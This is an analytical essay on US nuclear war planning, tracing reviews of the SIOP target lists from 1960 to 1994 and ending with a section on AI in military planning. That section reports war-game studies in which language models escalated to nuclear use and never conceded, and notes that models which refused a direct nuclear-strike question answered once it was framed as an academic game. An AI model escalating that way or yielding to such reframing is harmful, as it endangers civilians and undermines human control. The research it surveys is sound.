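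The briefers had stressed how objective their procedure was and how much of it they did by machine. The visitors found that it involved so many successive judgments that they considered the point scores, and the calculations based on them, "of very secondary importance". They thought some uses of the machines might be unsound, and they could not fully follow the staff's logic for assigning forces to targets. In two very important parts of the plan, the staff had worked out an answer by machine and then redone the work by judgment, leaving the machine results effectively unused. Censors removed the text that would identify them.

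Planners may have good reasons to overrule a computer, especially one with a poor program. Their decision is harder to review than a calculation, which a reviewer can rerun with different numbers, because he can check a judgment only if someone has written down the reasons for it.

Kistiakowsky thought these weaknesses did little harm in a plan for the whole alert force, which had so many weapons that the damage would be enormous in any case. They would matter more in planning for the smaller force that survived a surprise attack. He wanted the staff to bring in more competent programmers, for example from the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group.

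Censors also removed most of his reasons for reviewing the guidance, but the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff listed his objections in its own history. He thought the cautious damage criteria might lead to overkill and inflate the number of weapons required. He questioned why the plan concentrated on military forces even in retaliation, and why the follow-on force should join the first strike when the alert force alone would do so much damage.

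### An atlas and a city like Hiroshima

With spare time at the end of one visit, Rathjens asked for an atlas, picked the Soviet city that seemed most like Hiroshima, and looked it up in the plan. The staff had assigned it four weapons. As he remembered it, one had a yield of about four and a half megatons, 300 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and the three backups had more than a megaton each.

The damage rules partly explain the number of weapons. Rathjens vaguely recalled that the Pentagon's guidance called for 90 percent destruction and that the staff treated this as a minimum, aiming for 97 percent at many targets. Rosenberg, whom Unredacted cites, found evidence of the same figure. Rathjens put a weapon's chance of reaching its target at 50 to 70 percent. At 60 percent, three weapons would meet the 90 percent requirement, but 97 percent would take four, so treating 90 percent as a minimum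 would have added one weapon to those aimed at the city.

Neither percentage explains why the largest weapon was so powerful. By the usual rule that the area damaged by blast grows with the two-thirds power of yield, it would have caused the same level of blast damage as the Hiroshima bomb over about 45 times the area.

Rathjens compared the planned attack with an event whose results everyone knew, so he could make this check without settling any argument about bomber losses or warhead failures. But he chose only one city and did not describe its targets, which could have included an airfield or a military headquarters outside the built-up area. He was also speaking 26 years later. In the same interview he guessed that the attack would have killed 75 percent of the Soviet population, compared with the official estimate of 54 percent, although that estimate left out later deaths from fallout.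 A stronger check would cover a random sample of cities and list the targets in each.

### Why Eisenhower did not act

Rathjens recalled that Eisenhower was visibly upset by the visitors' account and expressed reservations about Power. The National Security Archive reports that Eisenhower later said the plan frightened "the devil out of me". Rathjens expected Eisenhower to replace Power as SAC commander within a week and was astonished when he didn't. He attributed this partly to the approaching end of Eisenhower's term, but more to the president's temperament.

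But the written report gave Eisenhower little reason to dismiss anyone. Kistiakowsky had told him that the staff was carrying out a policy Eisenhower himself had approved, and had advised him to let the plan take effect. Rathjens blamed the Pentagon's guidance as well as the planners, and he did not remember telling the president about the city like Hiroshima. To reduce the destruction, Eisenhower would have had to change the guidance in the last weeks of his presidency and soon after settling a bitter quarrel between the services.

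### Approval by briefing

The Joint Chiefs could have pressed the same questions when they met Gates and the senior commanders in Omaha on 1 and 2 December, but they approved the plan based on Power's presentation alone. Burke called the briefings "very smooth" and described great pressure to approve. Gates and the naval officers asked nearly all the questions.

Even so, they noticed several problems. What the staff called moderate damage looked pretty severe in photographs. Everyone except the Air Force officers seemed to agree that the required assurance of delivery was probably too high. Burke wanted new rules so that the attack would destroy each target "once instead of several times". He also recorded that the staff had dealt only superficially with the survival of American bases. Those at the meeting left all of these problems for the next plan.

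There was general agreement that a group in Washington, under the Joint Chiefs, should test the plan in a war game. Burke noted that the staff in Omaha might also test it, but said this "smacks of their inspecting themselves".

### The Navy's simulation and the end of the hand games

On 5 December 1960, three days after the meeting, Power ordered his own staff to begin a two-part war game of SIOP-62. In the hand game, teams of officers would play the two sides while a control group supervised. In the computer game, a mathematical model would simulate the attack with random outcomes.

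The work was well advanced in August 1961, when the staff received the results of a Navy simulation. Power rejected its conclusions, which he thought rested on unrealistic assumptions. He also complained that civilian organizations had taken part and might have compromised secrets about the strengths, weaknesses and tactics of American forces. He stopped all his staff's hand games, had the information from them destroyed, and asked the Chiefs to have other commands stop games involving SAC's forces. The Navy was confident that no secrets had leaked.

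Power's concern about secrecy was legitimate, since a leak of bomber tactics could have led to crew deaths. But it is unclear how destroying his own staff's work would protect information that the Navy's contractors had already seen.

In November the Chiefs barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans. They assigned games of the main war plans to the commands and to Power's staff, which made the self-inspection Burke had warned about the normal procedure. Commanders could still evaluate the parts of a plan that directly concerned them. In April 1962 the Chiefs told Power to run a comprehensive game of SIOP-63.

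One computer study of SIOP-62 survived. In it, the staff examined how many weapons would be lost before launch with a third or a half of the force on alert. They found that enemy attack would be the main cause of these losses, a subject the planners had treated lightly in 1960.

The staff also took charge of most of the other follow-up work. In the spring of 1961 the Chiefs told it to study its own methods, damage criteria and target scores. Power had already told them in February that the existing guidance was good enough for the next plan. When he submitted his study of methods in June, the Pacific commander's representative saw only minor changes and called for "a searching analysis of methodology and philosophy". SIOP-63 differed from SIOP-62 in important ways, but mainly because McNamara had imposed new guidance.

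### Counting the weapons around Moscow

Franklin Miller had much longer than Kistiakowsky to study the plan. He was in charge of American nuclear targeting policy from 1985 to 2001, according to All Things Nuclear's *The Honorable Frank Miller*. In the late 1980s he and a younger Pentagon colleague, Gil Klinger, began going through the SIOP in detail. The main source for their findings is Kaplan's 2020 book *The Bomb*. Kaplan interviewed many of the officials involved, so his account probably reflects those officials' view of SAC.

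*The Bomb Still Ticks* (Perkovich 2020) retells how Klinger drew a fifty-mile circle around Moscow and counted 689 weapons aimed at targets inside it, many with yields above a megaton. If the circle had a radius of fifty miles, that is one weapon for every 11 square miles. In Eden's example, a single 300-kiloton weapon sets fire to 40 to 65 square miles, so even if the weapons were spread evenly, the fires from several weapons would cover each part of the area.

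Klinger checked the plan much as Rathjens had with an atlas, by choosing a place and asking how many weapons would land there. Planners working target by target had no need to calculate that total.

*Reining in Nuclear War Planners* (Tannenwald 2020) gives another of Kaplan's examples, in which planners had aimed 69 warheads at one Soviet missile-defense site. Kaplan called the SIOP a "discombobulated aggregate of compartmentalized calculations". The damage formula can produce such a total if planners assume that interceptors will stop almost everything. If each warhead has only a 4 percent chance of destroying the site, 69 warheads give a 94 percent chance of destroying it. But the formula treats the warheads as independent, while a real site runs out of interceptors, after which later warheads have a much better chance. A planner who allowed for this would need fewer warheads.

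Calculating each target separately can also assign more weapons to a city than are needed. Suppose a ministry, a telephone exchange, a barracks and a rail yard stand so close together that one successful weapon would destroy all four. Four planners are each responsible for one target and must reach a 90 percent chance of destroying it. If each weapon has a 70 percent chance of success, each planner needs two, which give a 91 percent chance. Together the planners assign eight weapons, although two would meet the requirement for all four targets.

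The staff's rules made this worse. According to the Los Angeles Times, planners assigned four or more weapons to some valuable targets, such as underground command centers, and set damage expectancy unnecessarily high. The Pentagon review changed these rules and removed targets in the Soviet Union that had never had much value, including reserve airstrips and unoccupied alternate command posts.

### Who started the second review?

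Sources disagree on whether civilians or officers began the review. Tannenwald, following Kaplan, credits Miller and a group of Pentagon civilians, and dates the first effective effort to the Reagan administration. The Los Angeles Times reported in April 1991 that military leaders, "not civilians", had asked for the review. It quoted a former senior military official as saying that the strategic forces had "taken on a life of their own". It also reported that Butler had pushed for reform while head of strategic plans for the Joint Chiefs.

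Butler's memoir supports the claim that officers wanted a change. In the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's review of the book, *On Serendipity, Enlightened Leadership and Persistence*, the former British naval officer Robert Green writes that Butler was astounded to find in that job that the SIOP did not reflect presidential guidance or fit with NATO's plans. He also found that in many cases allied pilots would have risked their lives flying through air defenses to bomb targets that American missiles had already destroyed.

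The accounts may describe different stages. The newspaper described a two-year review that ended in March 1991, so the review began around the time Dick Cheney became defense secretary in March 1989. Miller and Klinger were already at work by then. Officers may have asked for the formal review while civilians supplied most of the analysis. The newspaper reported that a small team of senior Pentagon civilians carried out the review, with little help from the White House or other agencies. The Joint Chiefs endorsed the result before it went to Cheney for final approval.

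### Butler reads the target list

Butler took command of SAC, and with it the planning staff, in January 1991. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, he says he had never had access to the whole war plan before then, even in Washington, where his duties included policy for it. If the officer who passed guidance to Omaha could not see the whole plan, he could not check whether the staff had followed that guidance.

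Butler told the planners he wanted to understand the whole plan, and he set out to examine every target. He told Congress this was his "sanity check" of why each target needed to be struck and with how many weapons. After three months he had concluded that the plan was the most "grotesque and irresponsible" war plan ever devised, except perhaps for its Soviet counterpart.

By his count, there were 12,500 targets when he began and 3,000 when he left in 1994. To examine 12,500 targets in three years, he would have had to cover more than eleven every day, so he must have relied on his staff for much of the detail. His starting figure is hard to reconcile with others from the same period. *The Matrix of Deterrence* (Kristensen 2001) reports that several years of internal Pentagon review had already reduced the number from some 16,000 in the mid-1980s to about 7,000 in 1991.

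| Date | Targets | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s | about 16,000 | Kristensen |
| Before the cuts made around the revision of November 1988 | about 12,500 | Arkin and Norris |
| After those cuts | about 10,000 | Arkin and Norris |
| 1990 | 10,000 | General Jack Chain, in Tannenwald |
| Before the cuts reported in April 1991 | about 8,500 | Los Angeles Times |
| 1991 | about 7,000 | Kristensen |
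| 1994 | 3,000 | Butler |

Apart from Butler's figure of 12,500, the numbers decline fairly smoothly, although the sources may not all have counted the same thing. Butler may have been remembering the total from before the earlier cuts, or using a broader list. If about 7,000 targets remained in 1991, he removed some 4,000 of them, and other people were largely responsible for removing the 9,000 that had disappeared since the mid-1980s.

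SAC also lowered its estimate of how many weapons it needed. In 1990 Chain, Butler's predecessor, told Congress that SAC needed 10,000 weapons because of the length of its target list. In 1991, under Butler, SAC's analysts finished a force study called Phoenix, which used a rule of thumb of 20 warheads for every eight aiming points. At that rate, 6,000 warheads would cover 2,400 aiming points or, by Kristensen's calculation, 2,500 to 3,500 targets. The analysts assumed that any weapon that arrived would do the intended damage, so the extra warheads were only there to make up for those that failed to arrive.

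### How much the end of the Cold War explains

The two reviews differed in much more than their dates.

| | 1960 | 1989–1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A request from Eisenhower for a report | Cheney's approval and the Joint Chiefs' endorsement |
| Time | About a week | Two years, after earlier work by Miller and Klinger |
| Access | Briefings, and the assignments for at least one city | Detailed data on targets and weapons |
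| Compliance | The staff was following its guidance | The plan did not reflect presidential guidance, according to Butler |
| Effect on the plan | SIOP-62 took effect as recommended | Fewer targets and new rules on damage |

Butler gave much of the credit to timing, saying he had the opportunity to "end the madness" because he took command just as the Cold War was ending.

The order of events only partly supports him. If the numbers in the table are comparable, about 6,000 of the 13,000 targets removed between the mid-1980s and 1994 were gone by 1990. The planners made some of these cuts before the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, although relations with Moscow were already improving. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the Pentagon had cut the number by more than another third since then.

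Many of the problems the reviewers found also had nothing to do with Soviet politics. An empty command post was already a poor target in 1980, and aiming 69 warheads at one site would have been wasteful however hostile Moscow was. Only the roughly 1,000 targets in Eastern Europe lost their purpose directly because governments there had changed. In the spring of 1991, Pentagon officials still saw great uncertainty in Moscow and believed the Soviet Union was modernizing its long-range nuclear forces as fast as ever.

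The end of the Cold War did more to make the cuts last. The number of targets had fallen twice before, but planners had quickly found new targets for the weapons added to the arsenal. This time the arsenal was shrinking too. Officials expected an arms control treaty to reduce it from about 12,000 long-range weapons to 9,000, and the defense budget was falling. A weapon without a target could now be retired instead of assigned a new target. The collapse of the Soviet Union probably also explains much of the fall from 7,000 targets to 3,000, since Butler made those cuts while a former enemy was disarming.

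Obama's presidency is a rough test of what reviewers can achieve without such a change. According to *Principals with Agency*, a 2022 study of civilian deference to the military, Obama wanted to reduce the role of nuclear weapons, and his administration heard competing arguments from inside and outside the government. It reviewed nuclear policy three times over eight years, so it did not lack time or information, but the outcome was still the one the military favored. The study concludes that civilians often defer because opposing military advice is politically damaging, even when they have other experts to consult.

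Obama was trying to change national policy, which is harder than removing duplicate weapons from a plan. But his case suggests that in 1991 the reviewers needed Cheney's support and the Joint Chiefs' agreement as well as access and time. The end of the Cold War made that support and agreement easier to get, but someone still had to identify the redundant targets by counting the weapons aimed at the Moscow area and asking about each rule that had put them there.

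## Why the plans exceeded the stated political aims

Historians and former officials disagree about what caused the excess that both reviews found. Some blame the Air Force's desire for more weapons, loose instructions from Washington, the habits of the planners in Omaha, the large number of warheads, or secrecy. Others think the planners did roughly what presidents had told them to do.

### Service interest and the supply of weapons

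Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, said in a 1980 interview quoted by Burr that SAC's officers "never seemed to be satisfied that to kill once was enough". He said overkill had built up SAC's prestige and "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget". Johnson had seen the work from inside, but he was not neutral, because his own planning group in the Navy had argued in 1957 that a few delivered weapons would be enough to deter an attack.

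David Rosenberg's 1983 history, "The Origins of Overkill", supports part of this explanation. As Burr summarizes it, Strategic Air Command (SAC) became so powerful and independent that the other services could not stop it from planning massive attacks on long target lists. Intelligence estimates kept adding targets, which encouraged the Air Force to ask for more weapons. According to McGinnis-Welsh's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, Rosenberg called this practice "bootstrapping". The contents list of SAC's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) fits the pattern, running from the justification of targets to the "desired composition" of SAC's stockpile, although any honest study of requirements would follow the same order.

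The Navy wanted money too. Gerry Miller, a naval officer sent to Omaha in 1960, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gerry Miller, 1986* that services without a nuclear role "weren't going to be in the budget". He also thought SAC exaggerated the Soviet threat. For a war game in the spring of 1961, SAC's intelligence officers drew up a Soviet force to oppose three Polaris submarines. It included about 1,000 fishing trawlers, many equipped to hunt submarines. The Navy's list of 232 targets suited the submarines it hoped to buy, just as SAC's long list suited bombers and land-based missiles.

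Motives are hard to establish from memories. Miller's interviewer told him that Glenn Kent, an Air Force planner, insisted he had never heard anyone say they wanted to command Polaris. But in *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent writes that the dispute began when the Air Force's chief of staff recommended that SAC take control of the submarines.

A related explanation is that the country built warheads first and planners then found targets for them. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1991 that the Pentagon had lengthened its target list for decades to keep pace with warhead production. A former official complained to the newspaper that planners "seemed to have targeted almost every telephone pole". The practice went back to the first plan, SIOP-62. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that every weapon system due to become operational during the life of that plan already had a target.

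### Guidance without an upper limit

Kristensen puts more weight on the guidance, writing that presidents gave relatively vague instructions and left the experts to turn them into plans. Most administrations lasted only four years, a short time in the career of a nuclear planner. In *Guardians of the Arsenal*, Nolan (1989) argues that American nuclear strategy had not really changed, despite the efforts of virtually every president.

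In 1975, Henry Rowen, a former president of the RAND Corporation, described the planning process publicly in a study for a government commission on foreign policy. According to Burr, Rowen gave special attention to the difficulty of developing workable limited attacks. The interagency group of 1973, whose report the Office of the Historian published, had already found that no national policy document gave objectives for such attacks. It also called Nixon's existing criteria for strategic forces "vague and subject to varying interpretations".

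Some of the vagueness was deliberate. The 1964 review that Taylor circulated called the SIOP a "capabilities plan", whose results depended on the available forces and the current threat, and concluded that the guidance had to stay broad. The guidance for SIOP-64 had assumed more reliable missiles than the planners got, and they might have been unable to carry it out if it had been more specific.

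Gerry Miller called the 1960 guidance some of the best he had ever seen from civilian leaders, because it named the enemy countries and set a clear objective. But he recalled that nobody had defined how to carry it out, so a committee in Omaha had to interpret it. He also remembered the guidance as putting urban industry ahead of every other target, while the Chiefs' 1961 briefing lists the military objective first. After 26 years, he may have confused it with later guidance.

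Vagueness was not the main problem, as Schlesinger's guidance of 1974 shows. The copy published by the National Security Archive has sections on damage criteria, prohibited categories of target and optional withholds, but this detail did little to shorten the target list because Schlesinger set no maximum number of targets. He limited the damage sought at most aiming points, but his economic recovery goal required planners to cover hundreds of cities. He, too, asked for "capabilities plans".

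### Routine and secrecy

SAC's officers used what Burr calls "familiar methodology" to write the first SIOP. *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine* (Wyrick, 2016) traces their approach to the Air Corps Tactical School, which taught strategic bombing between the world wars. The school's graduates wrote the plan for the American bombing campaign of the Second World War, and Wyrick compares that plan with SIOP-62. He argues that the doctrine survived because SAC was isolated and because General LeMay strictly punished breaches of regulations and generously rewarded loyalty.

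Fred Kaplan emphasizes the division of labor. In his account, the SIOP was a collection of separate calculations, each reasonable enough to the people who made it, and his best evidence is the hundreds of weapons aimed at the Moscow area. The text of the briefing given to Kennedy, which the political scientist Scott Sagan got declassified, shows how planners could be satisfied with such a plan. The Chiefs concluded that SIOP-62 integrated the forces well and met the objectives in its guidance, but they did not ask whether a smaller attack would also have met them.

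Habit alone does not explain why so many of the planners' choices added weapons. Random mistakes would sometimes have left a target with too few. SIOP-62 did err in that direction by making no allowance for losing American bases, but the pessimistic failure rates, the high damage standards and the neglect of fire all raised the number of weapons. Caution may be the reason, because planners faced no penalty for assigning an extra warhead, but the services' self-interest would have produced the same errors.

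Secrecy made these choices hard to challenge. The first SIOP had its own security category, Extremely Sensitive Information. Burr thinks it is possible that no civilian official has ever seen the plan itself, though Franklin Miller's group certainly studied its contents in the late 1980s. The first press mention of the SIOP that Burr knows of came in December 1973, more than twelve years after the plan took effect. But secrecy cannot fully explain why the plan remained massive, because Kennedy, McNamara and Kissinger all learned enough about it to dislike it.

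### The defense of the planners

Presidents and their officials approved much of what the planners did. Eisenhower endorsed the mix of military and urban targets, and McNamara accepted SIOP-63. The National Security Archive concludes from the 1964 review that policymakers still accepted the plan's huge attack options. Their approval means less if they saw only a briefing. But in one case the pressure to hit cities harder came from Washington. Taylor's reviewers wanted to give urban and industrial targets the same priority as nuclear forces in a retaliatory attack from normal alert, because the Chiefs had just approved new objectives.

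The military also had an argument for attacking all at once. Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer, writes that neither superpower could risk riding out a nuclear attack, because its leaders could easily be killed or cut off from their forces. A commander who might receive only one order needed a plan he could carry out immediately. Air Force Colonel Richard Lee Walker suspected that policymakers who wanted more flexibility were overlooking the technical limits of target planning. Edward Kaplan's *To Kill Nations* defends the Air Force's leaders as more reasonable and responsible than their reputation suggests and credits them with building a credible deterrent, but accepts that their logic led to rigidity and overkill.

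These arguments justify some features of the plan better than others. Poor communications are a good reason for a simple plan, but a simple plan can be small, and commanders could have attacked the Navy's 232 targets more easily than 3,729. Unreliable weapons are a good reason to aim several at an important target, but they don't justify attacking an unoccupied command post.

The massive plans may also have deterred a Soviet attack. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that a country with a robust nuclear force expects to lose less in a nuclear war, which makes it more resolute in a crisis and strengthens deterrence. McGinnis-Welsh rejects this argument, citing David Logan's finding that nuclear superiority was not a significant factor in the outcome of crises. He also cites Robert Jervis, who held that deterrence depends on having enough weapons to destroy the enemy's cities, so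 having more weapons than the enemy brings no advantage.

Even if Kroenig is right, his argument is about forces. Soviet leaders could see many of the American bombers and missiles, but they could not read the target list, so a longer list could deter them only if it led the United States to build more weapons. Those weapons may also have increased the danger. Burr reports that former Soviet generals and defense officials told interviewers they had feared an American first strike in a crisis and had therefore believed for years that they needed a preemptive option of their own.

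### Did the plans go beyond their aims?

The criticism that the plans exceeded their political aims is only partly fair, because the aims were so ambitious. Eisenhower's officials wanted the United States to prevail in a general war, and Reagan's directive required it to. A planner with that instruction could justify a very large attack.

But the officials who commissioned Hickey's study had also asked for the "minimum number of enemy targets" that the United States had to be able to destroy to prevail. The staff classified 82 percent of SIOP-62's 3,729 installations as either necessary for the objectives or air defenses in the bombers' way. The remaining 674 give a rough measure of how far the plan went beyond such a minimum, but more of the excess came from what the staff counted as necessary and how much damage it required at each target.

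The mismatch is clearer in cases where someone outside the planning staff in Omaha could have checked a plan against its stated limits or aims without first deciding what it meant to prevail. Burr found that radiation from SIOP-62 would have exceeded the Joint Chiefs' limits, and radiation from SIOP-63 would also have exceeded them under some conditions. In the 1980s, an attack intended to spare cities would have destroyed them.

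### Testing the explanations against the target counts

Target numbers rose for decades while presidents called for more restraint, then fell quickly after 1989. The rise contradicted those calls less than it seems to, because Nixon, Carter and Reagan mainly wanted to be able to hold back parts of an attack, and Carter asked for wide coverage of targets in the same directive that called for this ability. The counts below are only roughly comparable because the sources may define a target differently.

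| Plan or force | Targets | Weapons | Weapons per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIOP-62, full force, 1961 | 3,729 | 3,267 | 0.9 |
| Full preemptive attack, 1971 | 6,500 | 4,200 | 0.6 |
| All-out attack before the cuts reported in 1991 | about 8,500 | about 12,000 | 1.4 |
| Force planned under the 1991 arms treaty | 2,500–3,500 | 6,000 | 1.7–2.4 |

The numbers of targets and weapons did not rise together, as they should have if planners had just found a target for each new warhead. Between 1961 and 1971, targets grew by 74 percent and weapons by only 29 percent. Over the next twenty years, weapons nearly tripled, while targets had a net increase of only about 30 percent. Kristensen puts the mid-1980s peak at some 16,000 targets. The list then shrank by more than half before the treaty had reduced the arsenal. The supply of weapons may explain why earlier cuts to the list did not last, and expected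 arms reductions may have encouraged the later cuts, but supply does not explain the timing.

The target list grew partly because Soviet forces grew, not only because of American bureaucracy. In 1961 Kaysen could find at most eight Soviet intercontinental missile sites, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had about 13,000 nuclear weapons. Planners who had to attack those forces needed a longer list. Changes in Soviet forces explain the list's later reduction less well, because the Soviet Union was still modernizing its forces when the Pentagon made its cuts.

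Service interest is consistent with the growth of the target list, but it doesn't easily explain why Butler, SAC's own commander, was cutting the list in 1991. A long list may have lost its value as a budget argument once Congress and the Pentagon were buying fewer weapons. Kristensen's account of the 1990s gives this some support. Butler's new command accepted fewer targets but resisted deep cuts in weapons, and the force it preferred in 1992 essentially became national policy.

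Reagan's 1981 directive was in force when the plan had some 16,000 targets, and it was still in force in 1994, when Butler counted 3,000. It set no upper limit on targets, so something else must have caused the drop.

Routine fits the evidence better than the other explanations. If staff added each new installation and seldom questioned old ones, the target list would grow whatever presidents said about restraint, and it could shrink quickly once someone questioned the rules. But routine does not explain why nobody succeeded in changing the rules before the late 1980s. Secrecy helps explain the delay, because the cuts came after Miller's group and then Butler gained access to the detailed plan. They gained access and challenged the routines within a few years, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

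Service interest and supply are even harder to tell apart, since a long target list justified new weapons, which then needed targets. Dated target lists from the 1970s and 1980s would help, but the government has not released them. Finding that most new targets appeared shortly before the services submitted their budget requests would suggest service interest, while finding that most appeared just as new warheads became available would suggest supply.

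## Applying the record to war plans generated by AI

### Planning programs in use by 2026

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach office in Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) described the project as a prototype for speeding up large-scale military planning. Thunderforge combines Scale's software with a platform from the weapons company Anduril and Microsoft's large language models. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive it first. According to the contract announcement, which MeriTalk quotes, AI agents would simulate scenarios and "refine proposed courses of action". In June, Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command was about to try Thunderforge in an annual exercise against a simulated enemy.

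The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy in January 2026 that named seven priority projects (Department of War, 2026). Under one of them, Agent Network, the department will develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.) Another project, Ender's Foundry, covers simulation.

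In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, writes that his team worked mostly with Maven, a military AI system that gave them access to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet. They asked for a single statement of the command's purpose. The models kept producing tidy, defensible answers, but each failed in a different place, usually by putting one of the command's roles above another. The planners eventually advised their commander to accept three separate roles.

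### Maven and the strike on Minab

The military also used Maven to choose targets in the 2026 war against Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

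Both statements can be true, but neither establishes what went wrong. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline overstates the finding, since AI was one of four causes. The investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had not published the results by late October.

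Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that the command also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A second program can catch the first one's mistakes only if it has different information. If both rely on the same old photograph, they will probably make the same mistake.

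### What the promises about nuclear weapons cover

The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that this clearly covers the decision to launch but may not cover recommendations about targets. He imagines a fully automated system that takes in radar data and gives the president a confident recommendation. The president would still decide, but with no other information.

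Planning is one of five functions of nuclear command in US doctrine, alongside managing the forces, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep it subordinate to human authority. This would still allow AI to draft an attack option that a human later approves.

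It is unclear whether AI is already used to generate nuclear war plans. Lin wrote in June 2025 that nobody outside government knew how any country used AI for any specific task in nuclear command. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. The New Republic later argued, from government documents and contracting records, that AI was entering the work that precedes a launch, while officials talked mainly about the launch itself. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* adds that current US policy does not address how AI rules apply to nuclear command.

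### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when playing leaders or advising them. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a war game. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

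In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

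| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with threats of strategic attack | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing.

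The percentages come from few games. They are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting twelve games against the other two models and both sides of one game against itself. In the sharpest contrast, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may account for part of the difference. Every game also had a winner, which may have discouraged concessions. Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

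A larger test came closer to the work of a planning staff. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations and asked them to recommend an action from a short list. They varied which country the model was advising and repeated every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers.

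The answers often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Advice to North Korea included a nuclear option 31 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn that some differences between countries may be reasonable, given their different nuclear doctrines. They had no human answers for comparison, so the benchmark cannot show whether a staff of officers would have been more consistent. The fixed list of answers was another limitation. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers, often to combine the listed actions or attach conditions to them.

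Wording also affects whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two invented countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons. Several of the nine models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

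The experiments do not rule out every use of such models. Peters (2026) argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the Pentagon should use them to study how wars escalate. Kenneth Payne also sees value in simulations, but only if researchers check them against what is known about human reasoning.

### Comparisons with Cold War planning

Writers on military AI seldom mention the SIOP, and the nearest comparison is with a war game. Air University's *Exercising Armageddon* describes a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith about the RAND Strategy Assessment System, which analysts built in the 1980s to study nuclear forces and escalation. Automated players called "Sams" made the American decisions by following written rules. Keith asked how well such simulations matched national security objectives, which is also the central question about the SIOP. In principle, a reviewer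 who disliked a Sam's decision could find the rule responsible. Lin explains that nobody can do this with a modern machine-learning system, because its "rules" are a vast set of numbers that people cannot interpret.

Lindsay (2023) expects armed forces that adopt AI to institutionalize their procedures further, because automated systems need orderly surroundings, and warns of "unmanageable administrative complexity". That description would also fit the planning staff in Omaha, with its machine cards, point scores and fifteen-month schedule. But the comparison has limits, because the staff would have had to keep thousands of weapons from interfering with one another even without computers.

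Denzel's argument applies more directly, although he was writing about campaign planning in one headquarters, not nuclear weapons. He argues that AI lets a staff produce balanced, complete-looking plans with so little effort that it can brief one before anyone has decided what matters most. But he also found such plans useful for comparison, because planners could see where each one failed.

### Would an AI planner repeat the old faults?

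An AI planner is more likely than a human one to pursue a number instead of the political aim. The officers who planned SIOP-62 had only a few months to raise their damage figures, while a program can keep looking for another half a percentage point for as long as it runs. Lin considers AI better suited to optimization, where people can measure the result, than to recommending courses of action. Planners can calculate the damage to an airfield but not whether the attack will persuade a government to negotiate, a gap the Pentagon noticed in 1977.

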